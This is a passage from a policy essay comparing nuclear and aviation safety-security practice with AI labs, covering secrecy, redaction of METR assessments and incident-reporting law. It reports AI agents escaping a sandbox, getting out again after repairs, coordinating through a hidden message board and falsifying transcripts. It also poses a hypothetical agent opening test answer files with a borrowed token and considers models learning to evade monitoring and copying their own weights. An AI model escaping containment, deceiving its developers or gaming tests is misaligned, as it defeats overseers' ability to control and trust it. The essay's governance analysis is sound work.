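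The operator's margin has fallen from 3 minutes to 2. A drill in the dark would show whether the operator really has those 2 minutes. If finding and turning the key takes 3 minutes instead of 1, the operator opens the valve with no time to spare, and the plant should probably move the gate.

Most of this work is asking people in the other department about things they already know. The security manager can do this without understanding reactor cooling, and the operator without knowing how the guards plan to fight. The rule gives them the reason they need to talk before the gate is installed.

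### The proposal to shorten the rule

The NRC may soon remove § 73.58. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal the agency published in June, would replace the rule with a broader duty elsewhere in its security regulations. Plants would have to evaluate and manage changes to their safety and security activities to prevent or limit harm to either. The NRC considers the current rule's detail better suited to guidance.

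A well-run plant would probably treat the gate the same way under either version, but the difference would matter at a careless one. The NRC's summary of the new duty doesn't mention telling the affected staff or list the kinds of change that count, so an inspector who found that nobody had consulted the operators might have less to cite. The timing is also a little odd, because the current text, as copied in Syfert's *10 C.F.R. § 73.58*, extends the duty to reactors licensed under part 53, a framework for advanced reactors that the NRC adopted only in March 2026.

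The change to § 73.58 is a small part of the proposal. The NRC would also stop requiring at least ten armed responders at each plant, cut tactical drills from four a year to two, and let some plants rely on police or other outside forces. It expects the whole package, which also covers drug testing and other matters, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. The agency maintains that plants would remain adequately protected. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), a statement by a science advocacy group, argued that owners could "dramatically weaken" their defences against terrorists.

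The NRC had apparently not finished the rule by late October. In *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, gHale (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the same presidential order.

### How far an AI lab could copy a nuclear plant

A lab could adopt something like § 73.58 without moving anyone to a new department. For example, before restricting access to a model's weights, it could arrange for alignment researchers to continue their most important experiments under close monitoring.

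The rule might also have helped before OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Before switching off the models' filters for the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI would have had to ask the people responsible for its sealed-off computing environment whether it could contain the models without the filters. Those people might still have said yes, because few people expected hundreds of agents to work together.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to theft. At a power plant, safety and security are both meant to prevent a large release of radioactive material, so one containment building can serve both functions. INSAG-24 doesn't treat theft as a major concern at most power plants, since few of them use fuel containing plutonium that could go into a weapon. An AI lab also has to prevent theft, so it has good reasons to coordinate safety and security but fewer protections that work equally well against accidents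 and adversaries.

Nuclear engineers also know much more than AI labs do about what can go wrong. They can trace how the failure of a particular pump or valve would lead to a release of radioactive material, and security staff use that analysis to decide which rooms need the most protection. Labs have no comparable analysis of how their models could cause harm.

Strong regulators also matter. The NRC inspects plants, can punish them for breaking the rules, and tests their guards with mock attacks known as force-on-force exercises. That pressure may be weakening. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reported a staff proposal to cut inspection of these exercises from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, and to let plants write the scenarios, subject to NRC approval. Even so, plants face more outside pressure than AI labs, which mostly choose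 for themselves which attackers to prepare for. A lab that adopted the nuclear rule voluntarily could also drop it when a release was running late.

The biggest difference between a reactor and an AI model is that a reactor may overheat, but it won't try to get past its security barriers. OpenAI's agents got out again after staff had repaired the damage. Reviewing each planned change in advance relies on people being the ones who make the changes. If a model can alter its own surroundings, a lab also has to keep checking that the barriers it approved are still in place.

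## Does the secrecy that security needs weaken safety?

Secrecy probably weakens safety, though by less than the best-known example, the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, suggests. Years before the accident, American officials told Japan's regulator about emergency measures that might have helped, but on terms that made the information hard to pass on. AI labs now face similar choices about what to tell outside evaluators and one another.

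### Why more readers help and hurt

Safety improves when many people learn of faults and near misses, because an engineer may overlook a fault that would be obvious to someone else. If one plant reports a faulty valve, another plant with the same valve can replace it before it fails. But anyone who learns of a weakness might pass it to an attacker, or store the details on a computer that an attacker can break into. The Canadian Nuclear Association's *Safety Versus Security* describes safety as gaining from transparency and security as relying on confidentiality.

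Safety and security staff in an AI lab would disagree most about information that both need. A map of the computers that hold a model's weights helps researchers judge whether the model could escape, but it would also help a thief plan a break-in. Other labs can use a report on a failed safeguard to check their own, but attackers can learn from it what to try. If a test shows that a model is very good at hacking, the result warns defenders and also shows spies which model is most worth stealing.

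A small calculation shows what the two sides are really arguing about. Suppose a lab shows a system to n reviewers. Each has a chance p of noticing a serious fault and a chance q of leaking what they have seen. If a missed fault costs 1 unit of harm and a leak costs L units, the expected harm is

(1 − p)ⁿ + L[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ].

Suppose each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of finding a fault and a 0.5% chance of leaking. If a leak is no worse than a missed fault, the best number of reviewers is about 30, and there is only a 4% chance that they all miss the fault. If a leak is ten times worse, the best number is 7, and the chance that they all miss it rises to 48%. The heads of safety and security could agree on both probabilities and still disagree about how bad a leak is compared with a missed fault, and therefore about how many reviewers to use.

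The formula assumes that reviewers find faults independently, but people with the same training tend to miss the same ones. It also leaves out a point in favour of openness, that a leak does much less harm once somebody has fixed the fault.

### What Japan's regulator knew about B.5.b

In February 2002, five months after the attacks of 11 September, the NRC ordered American nuclear plants to improve their security. Section B.5.b of the order told them to prepare for losing a large part of the plant to fire or explosions, for instance if terrorists crashed an airliner into it. According to Asahi Shimbun's *NISA kept U.S. plans for nuke plant failure to itself*, guidance from 2006 called for portable batteries, containers of compressed air, and staff who could open vents and run cooling systems by hand. The NRC classed the order as Safeguards Information, a restricted category, and it was still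 not public in 2016, according to the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security*.

A tsunami can leave a nuclear plant in much the same state as an airliner crash can. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi and knocked out the power its cooling systems needed. Shortly after midnight, the plant's director told staff to prepare to release steam from reactor 1's containment vessel. They opened the valves more than 14 hours later, about an hour before a hydrogen explosion in the reactor building, according to The Japan Times (2012). Critics thought a plan like the American one would have saved much of that time.

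*Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter from the final report of a Japanese government inquiry, gives the fullest account of what Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew. A senior NISA official visited the NRC in March 2006 to learn how American plants were preparing for aircraft impacts, and in January 2007 NISA obtained the material the NRC had presented. Other officials visited in May 2008, and one recalled that the NRC had offered a briefing only if they took no notes and made no recording. NISA later asked for the text of B.5.b, and the NRC refused.

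A NISA official gave The Japan Times a stricter account, saying that the Americans handed over nothing in writing and forbade the visitors to discuss the briefings with outsiders, even the companies that ran Japan's reactors. The two accounts conflict over the documents, but NISA admitted that it did not tell the companies.

NISA followed up on what it had heard, but slowly. It finished a study of aircraft impacts in November 2009, reviewed the results internally for a year, and in January 2011 adopted a step-by-step plan for moving towards regulation. When the tsunami struck, five years after the first visit, NISA was arranging another meeting with the NRC.

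### Was secrecy or inaction to blame?

NISA officials told the Japanese government inquiry that they needed a system for handling confidential information before they could discuss the measures with power companies. This is the clearest evidence that secrecy caused delay. But the officials also said they were short of staff and had thought a terrorist attack less likely in Japan than in the United States. Former officials told Asahi Shimbun that NISA had kept quiet because a total power failure did not seem an imminent threat.

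The secrecy was also much weaker by the time of the accident. In autumn 2007 the NRC published a draft rule that revealed the purpose of B.5.b, and in March 2009 it published a final rule with 14 similar measures. So for the two years before the accident, anyone could read an outline of what American plants had to do.

The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later admitted that it had missed several public clues. TEPCO's *How Did We Come to Know about B.5.b?* (2012) lists some of them, including a 2006 American scientific report that recommended water sprays for damaged fuel pools. European power companies had considered portable equipment as early as April 2001. Such clues are easier to spot in hindsight, but TEPCO subtitled its document "It Passed by Our Unobservant Eyes Many Times".

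The best test of the secrecy explanation is how Japan handled advice that was not kept from it. In 2007 the IAEA circulated a draft guide on managing severe accidents. A Japanese panel noticed that the draft covered fires, earthquakes and floods, whereas Japan's plans covered only failures that began inside a running reactor. Japan commented on the draft in 2007 and 2008 without mentioning this gap, and the IAEA published the guide in 2009.

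NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), from a commission set up by Japan's parliament, found that NISA, the nuclear regulator, had told power companies they need not plan for a total loss of power, and had then asked them to write the justification for that exemption. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, argued that NISA and TEPCO, the plant's operator, might well have foreseen a huge tsunami if they had followed international practice, which was not secret.

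Secrecy was therefore probably a minor cause of the accident. Even if the NRC had given NISA all of B.5.b in 2006 and let it tell everyone, NISA would still have been an agency that discouraged planning for blackouts. NAIIC concluded that the accident "may have been preventable" if NISA had passed the measures on and TEPCO had carried them out. It seems at least as doubtful that TEPCO would have carried them out as that NISA would have passed them on, although a TEPCO official told Asahi Shimbun that the company could have acted if it had received instructions about the equipment.

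It is also unclear how much the measures would have achieved. Nils Diaz, a former NRC chairman, said they would have eased the crisis. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan thought that formal rules for long blackouts might not have prevented the accident but could have helped operators respond. The commission's timeline, which uses TEPCO's computer analysis, shows how much time crews would have had.

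| Reactor | Start of core damage | Time since the tsunami |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 11 March, 18:50 | about 3 hours |
| Unit 3 | 13 March, 10:40 | about 43 hours |
| Unit 2 | 14 March, 19:20 | about 76 hours |

Three hours is very little time to connect pumps and batteries in the dark, among debris and aftershocks. The wave had washed away vehicles and heavy machinery, so it might have taken the emergency equipment too unless TEPCO had stored it well away from the shore. At units 2 and 3, trained crews with portable equipment would have had a much better chance.

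The information also seems not to have spread within NISA. Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, told the inquiry that NISA should have shared it with the people in charge of safety, although one of the visitors in 2008 was NISA's deputy director-general for safety examination. NISA's head of accident management said that it had not occurred to his side to bring in equipment from outside a plant.

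The NRC's fears about terrorists had some basis. *Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident on Nuclear Security* (Takeda, 2013) reports that a Japanese advisory committee was worried because the accident had spread information about how plants are built and drawn attention to their weak points. But in March 2012 the NRC publicly ordered American plants to keep key safety functions working if their installed power supplies failed. It did not have to publish any plant's defences to do this, which suggests that it could have shared the general idea with Japan's power companies much earlier.

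### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave few other details.

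The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to study the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

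Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the documents that would settle it are presumably the ones OpenAI considers sensitive. Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may honestly think a document is safe to share after removing the names and figures, while a security officer sees that it still reveals how a monitoring system works.

The researchers feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues know that three people lost their jobs over sensitive information but not exactly what they shared. A cautious employee would therefore tell evaluators less than the rules allow.

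No public evidence yet shows how strong this effect is. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was one of four organisations in the embedded assessments that OpenAI introduced the following month. But even an evaluator working in OpenAI's building can learn little if staff are afraid to volunteer information. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing the rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, with examples. Publishing them would reveal nothing about its systems.

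### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR also studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most readers have to take this largely on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

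According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that could help other developers move faster. The NRC, by contrast, was worried about terrorists. Anthropic's secrecy could help safety, because faster rivals could leave everyone less time to make models safe. It also has an obvious commercial benefit, and a reader can't tell which reason mattered more.

METR had negotiated one useful protection, the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Additional reviewers would be most useful in such cases, because other experts might interpret the evidence differently.

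A companion study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what the public can miss. It compared Anthropic's public claims from August with a private version of the report and other confidential data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

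*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, reports that the public version stated that AI had not yet sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of 2, while the private version added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor". If Brinsa's quotations are right, the public version left out an expression of doubt that would have helped readers and been of very little use to a thief.

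Such heavy redaction isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise. But that report was about the danger of AI agents going rogue inside the companies, and evidence on how quickly a company is improving its models is probably worth more to a competitor.

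### Security's own tradition of openness

Security does not always favour secrecy. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned how it worked, provided the key remained secret. Modern cryptographers mostly agree. The US government chose its standard cipher, AES, through a public contest in which experts tried to break one another's designs.

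Software companies also have a routine for publishing flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, which gets a fixed period to repair it before the finder can publish the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. Customers learn that they need the update, other programmers can avoid the same mistake, and the deadline stops the company from ignoring the report.

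Too much secrecy can also harm security. The IAEA's advisers wrote in 2023 that people working in nuclear security share too little information and therefore understand the threat less well. The Asan Institute's *Time for an Integrated Approach to Nuclear Risk Management* partly blamed an unjustified belief that sharing good security practice always reveals classified information.

These traditions work best when the defender can change the secret or repair the flaw, as when a lab replaces a stolen password in minutes. A lab can't recall a stolen model, and a nuclear plant can't easily move its pump room after someone publishes the floor plan. Jailbreaks may be only partly fixable. A lab may block one wording of a dangerous request while the underlying weakness remains in the next model, in which case a 90-day deadline would pass without a full repair.

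AI labs also face a problem that Kerckhoffs did not, because a published description of how a lab monitors its models could end up in later models' training data. Those models might then learn to avoid the monitoring. This is a good reason to withhold some details, but a better reason to build monitoring that still works when the model knows about it.

### Telling people enough to act

A lab could sort information into tiers by how much it would help an attacker and who needs it to prevent an accident, instead of publishing everything or nothing. The tiers might look like this.

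| Information | Who gets the details first | What the public gets, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the computers holding the weights | Security staff and a few vetted reviewers | General design principles, at any time |
| A failed safeguard | Labs that use a similar safeguard | The cause and remedy, after the repair or a fixed deadline |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Outside evaluators and the relevant government agency | The overall result and its main uncertainties, at release |
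| Evidence a competitor could use | Vetted reviewers | The conclusion and a list of what is missing at once; the rest after a fixed period |

Removing details from a document can greatly reduce expected harm even if it makes reviewers less effective. In the earlier calculation, where a leak was ten times as bad as a missed fault, the lab did best with 7 reviewers and an expected harm of about 0.82. Suppose the lab removes the details an attacker would need most, which makes a leak only as bad as a missed fault but also halves each reviewer's chance of noticing the fault, to 5%. The best number of reviewers is then 50, and expected harm falls to about 0.30. The lab would have to check that the details it removes are the dangerous ones.

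The Americans could quite easily have shared B.5.b without revealing which attacks worried them. Japan's power companies only needed to know that a plant should be able to cool its reactor and open its vents without installed power, and that portable batteries would help.

Vetted reviewers can see the confidential details and tell everyone else whether the company's claims are sound. METR's record shows that a reviewer with confidential access can still criticize the company. In March, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by a model and reviewed both its argument and its redactions. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

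But vetted reviewers are few, and they usually depend on the company for future access. They may also be unable to share what they learn. In the Fukushima case, NISA was in effect a vetted reader of B.5.b, but said it could not tell the companies that needed to act. A vetted reader needs permission to pass on at least a warning, or the authority to order a remedy without fully explaining why.

Delayed publication should have a release date. The NRC approved the industry's detailed B.5.b guidance in December 2006 but didn't release it until May 2011, two months after the Fukushima accident showed why others needed it. A lab could set an expiry date for each redaction at the outset and require a new reason for any extension. Commercial secrets about AI lose value quickly, so a year might be enough for many of them.

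### Who should decide?

A security chief who approves a disclosure will get the blame if an attacker uses it. If the chief refuses and another lab has an accident as a result, probably nobody will connect the accident to the refusal. So a lab that leaves these decisions to its security chief should expect too much secrecy. A head of safety has roughly the opposite incentive, and may know little about what an attacker could do with a harmless-looking diagram.

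One executive in charge of both security and safety would at least have to consider the harms of both secrecy and disclosure. The experience of the NRC, which regulates safety and security together, gives this idea some support. American plants benefited from B.5.b while the order was secret, and the NRC later turned similar measures into a published rule. The plants that did not benefit were abroad, where the NRC was not responsible for safety. A merged department at an AI lab would likewise have good reason to share a warning with its own researchers and much less reason to share it with a competitor.

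NISA's experience is less encouraging, because no procedure required anyone to ask whether its staff working on accidents should hear what its staff working on aircraft impacts had learned. If a lab merges safety and security into one department, their shared manager may settle a disagreement over disclosure privately, and the board may never hear that anyone objected.

A written procedure for withholding information would solve most of this problem, whether or not a lab merges the two functions. Anyone who wants to withhold safety information from people who could use it should record the reason and the date the restriction expires. If safety and security staff disagree, an executive should decide within a fixed number of days, and a board committee should see every refusal to share. An outside body, such as a government agency, should be able to hear appeals about information that other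 labs need, because nobody inside the company is responsible for accidents elsewhere. Outside evaluators should always be free to say that the company withheld something important, as METR was.

The board committee should be suspicious if the list of refusals is empty. In a large lab, safety and security staff will almost certainly disagree about disclosure several times a year, so an empty list probably means they have stopped writing their disagreements down.

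## Can one incident reporting system serve both?

People stop writing down their mistakes if doing so gets them into trouble. A lab could probably collect safety and security reports through one office, and would learn more that way than through two. But it would have to keep that office separate from the one that investigates leaks, because staff tell investigators much less. American aviation faced a similar problem in the 1970s, and its solution only partly fits an AI lab.

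### How a pilot reports a mistake to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to *CALLBACK* (2026), the newsletter of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

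The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to hear about near misses, but it also punishes pilots who break the rules. It asked NASA to collect the reports instead, because NASA neither enforces aviation rules nor investigates crashes. The FAA pays for the system, and NASA has run it since April 1976.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 500 feet above the assigned altitude, with no other aircraft nearby. The pilot fills in NASA's form, including a name and phone number. An analyst who knows the pilot's branch of aviation reads it and may call the pilot with questions. The analyst then removes anything that could identify the pilot and keeps the relevant details. NASA sends back the strip of the form with the pilot's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.

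That strip is useful if the FAA learns about the climb in some other way, such as from radar. The FAA may not use the NASA report as evidence against the pilot. If it proves the violation from other evidence, it still records the violation but waives the fine or suspension if the pilot sent the report within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has no other proven violation in the past five years. The waiver doesn't cover pilots whose conduct shows that they lack the skill to fly.

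Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice. Accidents are probably excluded because investigators already know that something went wrong and need to question witnesses by name. Crimes are probably excluded because the public would be unlikely to support a system that let a drug smuggler escape prosecution by filing a report.

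Even aviation's confidential reporting system makes an exception for security matters. NASA's analysts read each report before they remove the reporter's name, so they can pick out the few that should go to the police. This causes little trouble because pilots usually know in advance whether the promise of confidentiality covers them, based on whether the aeroplane crashed or had drugs on board.

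NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. AINonline (2025) put the monthly average for 2025 at 11,000. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 266 from air traffic controllers. It issued 36 alerts about particular hazards that month, about one for every 250 reports.

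These numbers show that people use the system, but it is harder to tell how much safer it makes flying. Chris Johnson is a computer scientist who has studied incident reporting in aviation, healthcare and the military. His chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, in his 2003 handbook, points out that near misses are much more common than accidents, so they can provide enough data for statistics when accidents are too rare. But many reports only remind an operator of a hazard it already understands and can't easily avoid, and the money spent on reporting might do more good elsewhere.

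A fall in reports is ambiguous too. When reports to a separate scheme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation dropped in 2025, the foundation said better training and safer flying might explain this, but cautioned that employees might be participating less. AINonline thought lower participation was more likely because reports to NASA had stayed high.

### Why the person who reports a break-in may become a suspect

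A security investigator wants to keep most of the information that NASA's analyst removes. Johnson's *Architectures for Cyber-Security Incident Reporting in Safety-Critical Systems* compares computers hit by a suspected attack to a crime scene. Investigators have to preserve evidence in a form a court will accept, and search for files the intruder has hidden, deleted or encrypted. They also need to know who was logged in and when, so a report without names is of little use.

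Reporting a security incident can also make the reporter a suspect. In *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a 2015 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Johnson recalled an incident in which a whole team of system administrators became suspects because they had identified the intrusion. The suspicion had some basis, since administrators have the access that an intruder wants, and someone who knows about a hidden break-in may have helped with it. But any administrator who saw what happened to that team would presumably hesitate to report the next intrusion.

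Security staff also tell fewer people what they find, and they can keep it confidential for far too long. In 2011, hackers stole secret values used by RSA's authentication devices, which many companies used to verify logins. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, which proposes adapting aviation's methods to computer security, describes how important facts came out only a decade later, when non-disclosure agreements expired. RSA had missed several chances to detect and stop the hackers, and other companies could have used that information in 2011.

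Safety and security staff draw different lessons from the same report. A safety investigator looks for a cause without which the accident would not have happened, and removes it. Johnson (2015), in *Organisational, political and technical barriers to the integration of safety and cyber-security*, points out that this works badly against a determined attacker, who will look for another way in. Misaligned models seem to fall between accidents and attackers. Changing how a lab trains a model may remove the cause of its behaviour, as with a fault, but if the lab only closes the gap the model used, the model may find another.

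### When nobody knows what kind of incident it is

All of this is hard to manage because people often can't tell a fault from an attack when they first notice something odd. Johnson describes a European air traffic service whose network for combining radar and flight plan data occasionally slowed down. The engineering supervisor investigated and found nothing, and the problem disappeared. The cause could have been a software bug, failing hardware or an attack. The supervisor was short of staff and in the middle of another upgrade, so the investigation stopped there.

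Some weeks later the network slowed down again, and this time engineers traced the problem to a program that recorded keystrokes. It had been running behind the organisation's firewalls all along, though it wasn't written to target air traffic control specifically. The safety engineer who dealt with the earlier slowdown had mistaken a security problem for a network fault and made a decision that was sensible for a fault. The site had no cybersecurity specialist, and its staff had never seen such a program in a working system.

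An AI lab has a third possibility to consider. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to tidy a folder of training data overnight. The next morning, the agent's log shows that it also opened 40 files from a colleague's project, including the answers to one of the lab's tests for dangerous abilities. The agent used a login token that the engineer had borrowed from another project, against the rules, because the approved one kept expiring.

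Perhaps somebody set the wrong permissions on those files and the agent followed a link. Perhaps an outsider hid instructions in the training data and the agent acted on them. Perhaps the agent searched for the answers because they would help it pass. Or perhaps the engineer opened the files and is blaming the agent.

If the report goes to a safety desk, an analyst removes the engineer's name, corrects the permissions and warns every team about borrowed tokens. That is the right response to a fault. But if an outsider planted instructions, the warning may reveal that the lab has noticed, and the logs that could identify the outsider may expire while the safety desk is writing the warning. If the agent was looking for the answers, the warning could alert it too, because many agents can read the company's internal messages.

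A security desk would freeze the engineer's account, copy the laptop and tell as few people as possible. This gives it a good chance of catching an outsider. But if the cause was an incorrectly set permission, other teams may not hear about it for months, and the engineer loses several days' work for being honest. The desk might also close the case once the borrowed token explained how the agent got in, without investigating why it tried to.

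A joint intake desk would put off the decision. In the first hour it would take only the steps that make sense under every explanation: pause the agent, cancel the token, and copy the logs and the agent's written reasoning to storage that no agent can alter. It would put the engineer's name in a sealed file and refer to the case by number. Speed matters because the relevant information is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a company knows it has had an incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which summarises the European Commission's view.

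Over the next day, the desk would ask each group of specialists for checks that could help tell the explanations apart. Security staff would check whether anyone had used the token from another machine and search the training data for hidden instructions. Alignment researchers would read the agent's reasoning and look for similar behaviour in other agents running the same model. The owner of the files would check who last changed the permissions. The desk would then pass the case on, or keep it if the results were still unclear.

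| What really happened | Safety desk alone | Security desk alone | Joint desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone set permissions wrongly | Fixes them and warns other teams | Fixes them, but few people hear why | Hands the case to safety after a day |
| An outsider planted instructions | May alert the outsider and lose the logs | Has a good chance of finding the source | Hands security a full set of logs |
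| The agent was looking for answers | May treat it as a permissions fault | May stop at the borrowed token | Hands alignment researchers the reasoning, with the agent already paused |

The desk could still get cases wrong. Johnson calls the person who sorts reports a "gatekeeper" and thinks a scheme depends heavily on that person's skill. If the gatekeeper dismisses a case, managers see only a summary, and by the time they ask for more, some of the evidence may be gone. He suggests that gatekeepers write down why they did not investigate, and that someone review the dismissed cases together, for example every six months. Reviewing them together might reveal a suspicious pattern, such as three slow networks, that a single report would not show. A lab could hold these reviews more often, since its agents produce incidents faster than an air traffic centre does.

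Johnson also proposed a joint group of safety regulators, security agencies and companies for incidents that concern a whole industry. But a company would contact the group only once it had some evidence of an attack, and the air traffic supervisor had none. A joint body needs to receive cases before anyone has classified them as accidents or attacks, or the hardest ones will never reach it.

OpenAI would need to connect its separate plans for safety and cybersecurity incidents. The safety plan takes in alerts from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press, but OpenAI acknowledges that the cybersecurity plan may also cover incidents the company has to report to the authorities. The centralised response it planned after the Hugging Face breach is a partial step towards having one team handle both kinds of report.

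### What labs must report, and by when

Legal deadlines are another reason for labs to combine their incident reporting. A company has a single deadline for notifying the authorities, regardless of which team learns of the incident first. If the law allows five days, and the safety team holds a case for four before security staff recognise a theft, the company has one day left to write the report.

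California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the copy of the law in the AGORA archive (*California SB 53*, 2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

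The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) sets deadlines for reporting incidents that range from 2 to 15 days, depending on the damage. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the EU could enforce the AI Act's rules on new general-purpose models from August 2026 and on older models a year later.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has happened or know enough to reasonably believe it has, according to a law firm's summary of the final version, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting.

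| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Weight theft | 15 days, if it causes death or injury | 5 days | 72 hours, if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | 15 days, if it causes death or injury | 5 days if the model copies out its own weights or causes another serious cyber breach; otherwise depends on the harm | 72 hours, if it causes death or injury |
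| Model deceives its developer | 15 days, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | No separate deadline | 72 hours, if this materially raises catastrophic risk |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, if it meets the definition of an incident | 2 days | 72 hours, if it meets the definition of an incident |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |

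The EU Code deals best with an incident whose cause is unknown. It sets the same five-day reporting deadline for theft of the weights by a person and for "self-exfiltration", where a model copies out its own weights. A lab that finds its weights on a stranger's server can therefore report before it knows whether a person or the model put them there. The first report must describe what the company knows about the events, but the root cause analysis can wait. The Code's definition of "insider threats" also includes AI models, along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

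California and New York each also set one deadline and one recipient for reports of theft and loss of control, but they usually require a report only after someone has died or been injured. If a foreign government stole a lab's most capable model but had not yet used it, the lab would probably not have to report the theft under either law. This is a strange gap, because a warning would be most useful in the days after a theft.

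The Hugging Face breach shows how far apart the deadlines are. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Counting from that day, the EU deadline would have been 25 July, if the Code covers an unreleased research prototype. New York's law would have allowed until 23 July had it been in force, and California's allowed until 4 August. But in both states the incident would have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts, but it is unclear whether that would have been enough.

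The reports also differ in how much anyone could learn from them. A report to California must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A report under the EU Code must describe the chain of events, the company's response and eventually the root cause, along with any related patterns the company has noticed, for example in data on near misses. An engineer at another lab could learn much more from the EU report, but neither text requires the authorities to share reports with other labs.

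California must produce an annual summary without company names starting in January 2027, and New York must do the same starting in January 2028. California's incident reports are also exempt from its public records law. These precautions against helping attackers are sensible, but a yearly summary would have reached other labs far too late to help them look for a message board like the one OpenAI's agents used.

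Incident reporting will probably expand. Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Later in November, the state proposed expanded incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state's recommendations are not yet law.

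None of these authorities is in NASA's position. California's office can send a report to other state agencies, and New York's can share one with the attorney general, who enforces the law there, so a company will have its lawyers read every report before sending it. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether that will hold in practice. Some security researchers have wanted something closer to the aviation model. A proposal on the Shostack + Friends Blog accepts that compulsory reporting would produce better data, but suggests that a voluntary scheme for hacks and near misses might be cheaper and easier to set up.

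### Would staff trust a desk that works with leak investigators?

Legal deadlines apply only to what a company knows, and it learns much of that from employees who could have said nothing. Most labs would probably endorse a just culture, but an employee has to decide whether to report a mistake before knowing whether the company will see it as honest or reckless. The engineer with the borrowed token made an understandable mistake, but a leak investigator might reasonably call it reckless.

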